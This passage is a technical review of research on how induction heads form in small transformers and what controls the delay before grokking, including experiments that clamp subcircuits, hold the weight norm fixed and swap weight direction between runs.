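Adding more classes slowed the development of matching but not copying, and adding more labels greatly slowed copying but not matching. This makes sense because a network that sees more characters has to distinguish them more precisely, and one with more labels has to reproduce more of them.

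When the researchers clamped only the first layer and let matching and copying develop together, both changes to the data slowed learning, and the difference between their effects disappeared. Treating the induction head as one unit would therefore have hidden this difference. The main results on subcircuits held for five sets of starting weights. The results on classes and labels held for most of these sets, although in some ordinary runs the network learned 15 labels as quickly as 10.

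Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder. They did not test this.

### Training with one induction head

Ablations of the finished network showed that its induction heads are partly redundant. To test whether the network needed all of them while learning, Singh and colleagues retrained it from the same starting weights with only one of the eight second-layer heads active, once for each head. All eight runs reached near-perfect accuracy, though the loss dropped somewhat later than in the full network.

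No particular second-layer head is therefore a prerequisite for learning the task, and the additional heads mainly speed it up.

Head 3 learned fastest when trained alone and emerged first in the full network, which fits the idea that heads compete to reduce the loss and the fastest becomes the strongest. But the rest of the order does not match. Head 1 emerged second in the full network, yet it was the third slowest when trained alone. Singh and colleagues suspect that Head 3, once formed, helps Head 1 develop. When they trained the network with only Head 3 and one other head, the loss curve came close to the full network's, but the order still did not match. When a head emerges therefore depends partly on which other heads are present, so it is a poor measure of how readily the head could have formed alone.

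### An induction circuit described by three numbers

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) simplifies the problem enough to analyse the training mathematically. Each prompt lists N items, each followed by its label, then repeats one item, and the network has to produce that item's label. Items and labels are random vectors of length D, so the network cannot memorise them. The network has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a linear output layer. Each attention layer appends its output to the existing vector instead of adding it.

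This network has 28D² weights, or 28,672 if D is 32, but Muşat and colleagues proved that training can change them in only 19 independent ways, whatever the size of the network. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that each step uses the average gradient over all possible prompts, and that the random vectors have no preferred direction.

Most of the simplification comes from the last assumption, that the vectors have no preferred direction. Rotating all the items and labels then leaves the data as a whole unchanged, so the average gradient must be consistent with every such rotation. Very few matrices meet this condition. For a block of weights that compares one item with another, for instance, only multiples of the identity matrix do, so a single number describes the entire block. Weights that are all zero already have this structure, and each update preserves it. The final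 weights also had the predicted structure in ordinary training with random batches.

Three of the 19 numbers become much larger than the rest and together form an induction circuit. The first, α, makes each label attend to the item before it. The second, β, makes the final item attend to the label that has copied information from a matching item. The third, γ, sends the retrieved label to the output.

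Muşat and colleagues then trained the network with only these three numbers free to change. The circuit formed in much the same way, slightly sooner, and the loss fell as before. This is strong evidence against a shared cause inside the network. In a language model, many other changes happen while induction heads form, and any of them might contribute to the improvement. This network had only 16 other numbers that could change, and the loss fell with all of them fixed. Training those 16 while holding the three fixed would show whether the network had any other way to reduce the loss.

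### Predicting when the circuit forms

With only three numbers left, Muşat and colleagues could write down the loss exactly. They assumed that the input vectors are all at right angles to one another and that the question is always about the last pair in the list. The loss is then

L = 1 − 2γ × s/(s + 2N − 1) + γ² × (s² + 2N − 1)/(s + 2N − 1)²,

where s = exp(β × e^α/(e^α + 2N − 2)).

The fraction s/(s + 2N − 1) is the attention that the final item gives to the correct label. Before training, α and β are zero and s is 1, so the attention is spread evenly over all 2N earlier tokens.

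Even then, the second layer returns the average of everything in the prompt, which includes a little of the right label. Passing some of that average to the output reduces the loss, so γ starts to grow immediately, at a rate of 1/N. Once γ is above zero, better attention in the second layer also reduces the loss, so β starts to grow. β can grow before the first layer has learned anything because an untrained first layer already adds a little of each item to its label. α is the last to grow because its growth rate contains both β and γ as factors.

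Muşat and colleagues proved that the three numbers always reach one half in this order when N is large enough. The time γ takes grows in proportion to N, and the times β and α take grow in proportion to N². The whole circuit therefore takes about four times as long to form when the number of pairs doubles. The times measured in training runs with different values of N followed this scaling.

All the parts rise together in the toy model, but this result shows that they can form in a definite order if one of them is useful before the others work. β and α still appear so close together that the researchers lowered the threshold for these two from 0.5 to 0.1 to make the gap easier to see.

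The order in which the parts form also doesn't follow from how the finished circuit works. In both this network and the language model that Hoogland and colleagues studied, the induction head uses information that the first layer has moved. But previous-token heads formed first in the language model, while attention to the previous token forms last in this network. One likely reason is that previous-token heads have other uses in natural text, so they can develop before any induction head uses them.

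A formation time that researchers derive from the mechanism and then confirm is much better evidence than two curves that happen to rise together. As with the accuracies that Minegishi and colleagues predicted, few rival explanations would make the same prediction. In this case, the circuit and the capability both take about 64 times as long to appear with 64 pairs as with 8, whereas a time simply proportional to N would increase only eightfold. Researchers can also use the derivation to predict what would happen under untested conditions, which a causal claim requires. In this network the loss depends only on α, β, γ and N, so explaining how α, β and γ grow also explains why the loss falls.

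However, the runs that tested the formation times used the same simplifications as the proof, including zero starting weights and only three trainable numbers. They show that the mathematics correctly describes the simplified network, but they don't show whether ordinary transformers follow the same rule.

In language models, longer text sequences apparently make induction heads appear sooner, unlike in the task that Muşat and colleagues analysed. By the formula that Aoyama and colleagues fitted to ordinary training runs, doubling the sequence length makes induction heads appear in about 35 per cent fewer steps. The difference probably arises because a language model predicts every token of a text, so a longer text contains more chances to use repetition. In Muşat and colleagues' task, the network makes one prediction per prompt, and a longer prompt only adds distractions.

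### Simpler strategies that help or get in the way

Two earlier studies looked at what a network does just before the induction circuit forms. Reddy (2023), in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, trained a two-layer attention network with a classifier on top. Each prompt contained eight labelled items, with 32 possible labels. Before the sudden improvement, accuracy rose slowly as the network learned to pick one of the labels in the prompt, which raises the chance of being right from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. Over the same period, the final item began to attend more to labels in general.

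Both changes came before the induction head, so on timing alone either might have led to it. Reddy separated them with a simplified model that had one parameter for attention to labels in general. When Reddy fixed that parameter at zero, the induction head still formed suddenly. To remove the guessing strategy, Reddy reduced the number of labels to eight and put all of them in every prompt, so picking a label at random from the prompt gave no advantage. Only two of six runs learned to use the prompt properly, and the other four ended in a worse solution. The full network also became unreliable.

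Reddy explains this with a loss formula that has three nested parameters, much like the one that Muşat and colleagues later derived. With L labels in total and N in each prompt, the initial push on the output parameter is

(L − N)/(L × (2N + 1)).

This is about 0.044 with 32 labels and eight pairs, but zero when every label appears in the prompt. Learning to guess trains the output layer, which the induction head later depends on. Without that early training, the network starts where the loss is almost flat, and small differences determine whether it learns the induction solution.

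Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, found a simpler strategy that seems to have the opposite effect. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences built from two or three distinct symbols, where each symbol's probability depends only on the symbol before it. These probabilities differ between sequences, so the model has to estimate them from the sequence itself. Early in training, the model treats all symbols as equally likely. It then predicts each symbol according to how often it has appeared so far in the sequence, and the loss levels off. Finally, the loss drops sharply as the model learns to count how often each symbol has followed the current one, which requires an induction head.

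To test whether the intermediate strategy helps, Edelman and colleagues trained models on sequences in which a symbol's overall frequency gives no useful information. These models learned the final solution faster and without a long plateau, even when tested on the original kind of sequence. An analysis of a simplified model suggests that the plateau occurs because early training pushes the first layer to attend to the current symbol, which suits simple counting, whereas the final solution needs it to attend to the previous one. The changed sequences may also have been easier in other ways, and the researchers say only that the simpler solution may cause the delay.

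The loss curves in the two studies look much the same, with a slow phase followed by a sudden drop. The researchers had to change the data to find out that one simpler strategy helped the induction head form while the other probably delayed it.

### Tasks with few alternatives to induction

All these experiments use tasks that offer few ways to reach a low loss other than induction. Singh and colleagues assign labels at random in every prompt, and Muşat and colleagues use new random vectors, so memorisation cannot work. A network that succeeds almost has to find the matching item and copy its label. Because this design ties the circuit to the loss, it would be surprising if one changed without the other. The experiments add an account of how the parts of the circuit depend on one another and which part delays the rest.

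Even a small task can allow more than one solution. In Reddy's main task, each class keeps its label, so the network can memorise the labels instead of reading them from the prompt, and it tends to do so when there are few classes. For the experiments on how induction heads form, Reddy added prompts with new classes because these made the network learn to use the prompt sooner. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a setting in which in-context learning emerges and later fades as another strategy takes over. In-context learning persisted when the example in the prompt was identical to the query item.

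Singh and colleagues also found that the loss still fell smoothly when they forced the clamped head to attend only to the wrong label. The network used an alternative mechanism, copying both labels from the prompt and subtracting the wrong one. When the task had only two labels, they sometimes saw heads that attend to the wrong label, called "anti-induction" heads, develop without any clamp.

The random starting weights can also affect which circuit forms. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) extended the earlier mathematical analysis to a broader family of tasks, including some that several circuits can solve. They found sharp boundaries between the starting weights that lead to one circuit and those that lead to another. They proved that training that starts within their simplified description stays within it,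 but have only experimental evidence that training from other starting points moves towards it.

Natural text offers many more ways to reduce the loss. When Şahin and colleagues used HAPAX to suppress copying in models with 1 billion and 2.8 billion weights, few-shot learning still developed. Clamping is also harder to apply to such models because it requires a perfect version of the part being clamped. The right attention pattern is obvious for every prompt in the image-labelling task, but an induction head may do several jobs in natural text, and nobody can yet write down the ideal output for all of them.

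## Testing what triggers grokking

When a network groks modular addition, its Fourier circuit grows stronger, its memorised answers fade and its weight norm changes. The weight norm measures the overall size of the weights and is the square root of the sum of their squares. Nanda and colleagues noticed that each of the three phases they identified corresponds to a bend in the weight norm curve.

*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) tracked the weight norm in 20 runs, 14 of which had a real delay between memorising and generalising. In all 14, the norm was lower when the network generalised than when it had memorised, typically by more than half. The curves would look the same whether shrinking weights set off the circuit's growth or the circuit grew for other reasons and allowed the weights to shrink.

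### Two explanations of the delay

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, attribute the delay to the norm. They trained networks with the norm held at various values and compared the losses. Training loss is high at small norms and near zero above a certain value, so its curve looks like an L. Test loss is lowest around an intermediate norm, w_c, and rises on both sides, like a U. A network with too large a norm can therefore fit its training data without generalising. Weight decay at rate γ then shrinks the norm from its initial value w₀ until it reaches w_c, after a time of about

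t = ln(w₀/w_c)/γ.

Halving the weight decay should therefore double the time to generalise. This held in a one-layer transformer learning modular addition, where the time to generalise was inversely proportional to weight decay over a roughly hundredfold range. When Liu and colleagues started the same network with smaller weights and held the norm of its weights constant, test accuracy rose at almost the same time as training accuracy.

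In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) develop Nanda and colleagues' idea that weight decay favours the generalising circuit over memorisation. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large output scores from a small weight norm. If the generalising circuit is more efficient but slower to learn, the network memorises first and switches to that circuit later.

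A memorising circuit becomes less efficient as the dataset grows, because it has to store something for every training example, while a generalising circuit does not. At some critical dataset size the two should be equally efficient. Varma and colleagues used this to predict "ungrokking", in which a network that has already grokked returns to memorising if it trains further on too few examples. In their experiments, test accuracy fell from near-perfect to near zero over a narrow range of dataset sizes. This range was the same for different strengths of weight decay, as they had also predicted.

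"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" also tested for "semi-grokking", in which the delayed improvement stops at middling test accuracy because the memorizing and generalizing circuits are about equally efficient. At least six of 200 runs near the critical dataset size clearly showed it. The theory allowed this result but did not require it, so ungrokking is better evidence for the theory.

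Ungrokking shows that the amount of data affects which solution a network ends up with. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) points out that how long the switch takes is a separate question. Varying the weight decay does not show whether the norm or the circuit's efficiency explains the delay, because weight decay both shrinks the norm and favours the efficient circuit.

### Grokking while the norm rises

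Golechha (2024), in *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks*, used the handwritten-digit network from *Omnigrok* and changed its loss to

L′ = L − δ × Σ w²,

which rewards larger weights. With δ at 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, the norm kept rising and the network still grokked. Golechha concluded that the norm usually correlates with grokking but does not cause it.

The result supports the conclusion that a network can grok without a falling norm, but not that the norm has no effect on when grokking happens. Golechha kept weight decay on at 0.01, so this is not an example of grokking without weight decay. In a second experiment, on film reviews, the norm fell as usual. Digit recognition may also be a poor guide to modular addition, because Chou and colleagues found that the digit network's internal representation deteriorated during the plateau.

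Modular arithmetic also provides counterexamples. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) reports grokking with plain gradient descent, no weight decay and a rising norm. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports the same with Adam, a more elaborate training algorithm. Varma and colleagues accept that grokking without weight decay leaves their explanation incomplete, and suggest that gradient descent itself may also favour efficient circuits.

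### Holding the norm fixed

Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested how the weight norm affects the delay before grokking. They trained a small network with no attention layers to add numbers modulo 59. In ordinary runs it grokked at a norm of about 55, whether it had trained on 30 or 65 per cent of the pairs, so there appears to be a threshold the norm has to reach.

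They then repeated the training from the same starting weights. Starting after memorisation but before grokking, they rescaled all the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen level. The table gives medians over 16 random seeds.

| Held norm, relative to the usual norm at grokking | Held norm | Steps to grok |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 46.4 | 1,492 |
| 1.00 | 54.6 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 62.8 | 13,426 |
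| 1.30 | 71.0 | 27,925 |

The network grokked at every level, so there was no threshold in this range. A finer set of levels showed that the time to grok, T, grew exponentially up to a relative norm of 1.25:

T ∝ e^(7.64ρ),

where ρ is the relative norm. Raising the norm by a tenth of its usual value therefore slightly more than doubles the time. Above 1.25 the growth slows down.

None of the runs at 1.30 grokked within 20,000 steps. Truong and colleagues had earlier stopped there and concluded that a high norm prevents grokking, but most of those runs grokked when allowed 30,000 steps.

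Rescaling the weights once and then letting the norm change freely altered the median time by a factor of only 1.2, because training soon brought the norm back. The norm has to stay high to cause a long delay. Truong and colleagues also argue that no setting of weight decay could produce the slow, high-norm runs. This is doubtful, because they compared only weight decays of 1 and above, and elsewhere they report that with a weight decay of 0.3 the network groks at a norm of about 63, the same as in the 1.15 condition.

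The exponential pattern also appeared, about twice as steep, in a one-layer attention model without LayerNorm, an operation that rescales the vectors inside a network to a standard size. With LayerNorm, the size of most weights hardly affects what the network computes, and no single norm controlled the timing of grokking. On sparse parity, holding the norm high had the same effect as weakening weight decay.

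### How the norm causes the delay

Larger weights also produce larger output scores. Once a network has memorised its training pairs, large scores give the correct answers probabilities close to 1, so the loss and the updates become very small. Truong (2026), in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, separated the effect of weight size from that of score size by dividing the scores by a fixed number, called a temperature, before computing the loss. This lowers those probabilities without changing the weight norm.

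With numbers modulo 59, raising the held norm by 15 per cent increased the time to grok from 3,675 to 12,600 steps. Dividing the scores by 1.5 reduced this to 4,700 steps, and dividing by 1.7 reduced it to 3,450. Restoring the scores to their original scale removed an estimated 83 per cent of the added time for this modulus and 89 per cent for modulus 97. Memorisation took about 200 steps throughout, so dividing the scores had not simply sped up all learning.

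The norm is still a cause of the delay in Woodward's sense, because it affects the delay through the scale of the scores. But anyone who controls only the norm can miss this more direct cause. The norm's effect also depends on the loss function. When Truong trained with squared error, which fixes the scale of the scores, the higher norm still lengthened the time to grok, but by a factor of less than two instead of 3.4.

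### Swapping norm and direction between runs

If the norm affects when a network groks, something else must determine which circuit it learns. In *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction*, Truong (2026) investigated what determines the set of frequencies a network settles on, using one-layer transformers that learned to add or multiply modulo 59.

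A network's list of weights θ can be written as

θ = r × u,

where r is the norm and u is the direction, which contains the signs and relative sizes of all the weights. Truong took checkpoints from two runs that had not yet grokked, combined the norm of one with the direction of the other, and continued training. There were ten pairs of runs for each task, and no run appeared in more than one pair.

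Truong identified the final circuit by comparing the strengths of the frequencies in its embedding with those in each parent run after grokking. In all 40 combinations, the circuit resembled that of the run that supplied the direction. A random direction equally far from the original produced a circuit that resembled neither parent, so the result depended on the specific direction supplied.

The weights already favour a particular circuit before test accuracy jumps, which agrees with the evidence from restricted loss that the circuit starts to form early. This is more informative than the finding that the norm does not determine a set of frequencies, which is expected because the norm is a single number.

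Giving a network another run's norm moved its delay only about 30 per cent of the way towards that run's delay. This probably does not contradict the exponential pattern, because Truong changed the norm once and then let it drift, and a single rescaling also had little effect in the earlier experiment. But the network's delay stayed closer to the delay of the run that supplied its direction, so direction influences timing as well as the choice of circuit.

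Truong also moved the direction gradually from one run's to the other's, keeping the recipient's norm at its original value for the transplant. The final circuit usually switched abruptly from one run's to the other's. High-norm recipients switched after a small change in direction, while low-norm recipients switched only after a much larger one. Truong takes this to mean that the norm governs how easily a new direction can overwrite a circuit. But the low-norm networks were also closer to grokking, and their circuits may have been more developed. This comparison has the same weakness as an argument from timing because the recipients already had different norms.

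The results cover one architecture and two closely related tasks. The frequencies in the embedding are also only a partial description of a circuit.

### Imposing the right structure, or the wrong one

Howe (2026), in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, came closer to intervening on the circuit. A one-layer transformer without LayerNorm learned to add modulo 97 from 30 per cent of the pairs. Howe added a second loss that sorts the training examples into groups and pushes the network to give similar internal vectors to examples in the same group and different vectors to the rest:

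L = L_answer + λ × L_group.

Only the grouping differed between conditions. The true structure groups pairs with the same sum, such as 50 + 80 and 10 + 23, which both give 33. The coherent wrong structure groups pairs with the same difference, such as 50 − 80 and 80 − 13, which both give 67. The shuffled structure keeps the true structure's group sizes but assigns examples to groups at random, so the network can learn it only by memorising.

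The true structure also raised the norm from about 50 to between 105 and 150. As a control, Howe trained ordinary networks while forcing their norms to follow the same path. Every run had up to 50,000 epochs to reach 95 per cent test accuracy.

| Training | Runs that generalised | Fastest run (epochs) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 of 10 | 5,500 |
| True structure | 22 of 30 | 2,000 |
| Coherent wrong structure | 14 of 15 | 12,950 |
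| Shuffled structure | 0 of 20 | None |
| Ordinary, with the norm matched to true-structure runs | 0 of 15 | None |

The fastest true-structure run generalised 2.75 times as fast as an ordinary run from the same seed. At the highest of three strengths, λ = 1, six of ten runs generalised faster than their ordinary counterparts and two stalled. At the two lower strengths, the typical run was slower than ordinary training. The true structure can therefore speed up grokking, but it also made generalisation less reliable.

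Howe attributes the stalled runs to the added loss, which helps build the right structure but also inflates the norm, slowing the network down if the structure does not form soon enough. When Howe kept the true structure but held the norm at 45, all ten runs generalised, typically 8.6 times as fast as ordinary training. This fits the explanation, but a low norm also speeds up grokking on its own. Howe's companion study, *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (2026), found that ordinary training with a held norm could match its fastest method, but only at exactly the right norm. Adding structure kept training fast over a wider range of norms.

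The coherent wrong structure helps to show what kind of structure matters. A network can compute differences from the same sines and cosines as sums:

cos(α − β) = cos α cos β + sin α sin β.

Only the sign of the last term differs from the formula for cos(α + β). The wrong grouping therefore encourages components that the addition circuit can use. It was usually no faster, although the best run took 36 per cent less time than its ordinary counterpart. In the companion study, Howe grouped examples by ranges of size. The network can learn these groups, but periodic waves do not express them well, and only one of 15 runs generalised. The shuffled runs therefore probably did not fail only because their groups were random.

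Grouping examples can help even when the groups are made without using the answers. In the companion study, Howe grouped only pairs such as 50 + 80 and 80 + 50, which indicates to the network that order does not matter. All 15 runs generalised, typically 2.7 times as fast as ordinary training.

The zeros in the table do not show that generalisation was impossible. Shuffled groups also give the network a competing task, and at the highest strength they delayed even memorisation to about 10,000 to 15,000 epochs. In the norm-matched runs, the norm was at least twice its usual level. Doubling the norm would make generalisation take about 2,000 times as long if the exponential pattern held that far. The pattern flattens well before that point, so the true factor is unknown, but 50,000 epochs may still have been too few.

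### When a network generalises and which circuit it learns

Truong and colleagues suggest that circuit formation determines what a network learns and the norm determines when it generalises. The swaps support the first claim, since the direction of the weights before grokking largely determined which frequencies the network used. But the norm is not the only thing that affects when a network generalises. Direction also affected the delay in the swaps, and Howe changed the delay by imposing structure.

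*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) adds some evidence that the norm is not the only thing that affects when grokking happens. Mixing the internal vectors of different examples at every training step, with the norm held constant, delayed grokking by about 5,000 steps on average over ten seeds.

Howe's results seem to conflict with the exponential pattern, because true-structure runs generalised at norms where ordinary training failed within the same number of epochs. A difference in certainty may explain this. The network gave its answers probabilities above 0.99 in the norm-matched runs, while the added loss kept them at around 0.6 to 0.7. A high norm delays generalisation mostly by making the network too certain, so it should cause less delay when another part of the loss prevents that. Avoiding excessive certainty was not enough, though, because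 the shuffled structure also kept the probabilities down and none of those runs generalised.

For the formation claim, the norm may cause both the circuit's growth and the jump in test accuracy. The circuit would still have a role, because Nanda and colleagues' ablations showed that the trained network uses it to produce its answers. The norm might delay generalisation by slowing the circuit's growth, by preserving the memorised answers that interfere with the circuit, or both. Truong and colleagues measured the growth of the Fourier pattern in ordinary training but did not manipulate the circuit. Computing restricted loss throughout the fixed-norm runs would show whether a high norm slows the circuit's growth.

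Howe's experiment supports the formation claim more directly, because changing the structure the network had to represent changed whether it generalised within the time allowed. Howe also reports that measures of internal structure rose before generalisation in every run that generalised, but that order alone is weak evidence. *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (2026) found that another early sign of the circuit was a poor predictor of when grokking occurred.

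None of the three experiments blocked the Fourier circuit while leaving the rest of training unchanged. A closer test would suppress the periodic components during training, match the norm and output scores to those of an ordinary run, and continue long enough to show whether generalisation was delayed or prevented. If the network still generalised as early as in the ordinary run, the formation claim would be false.
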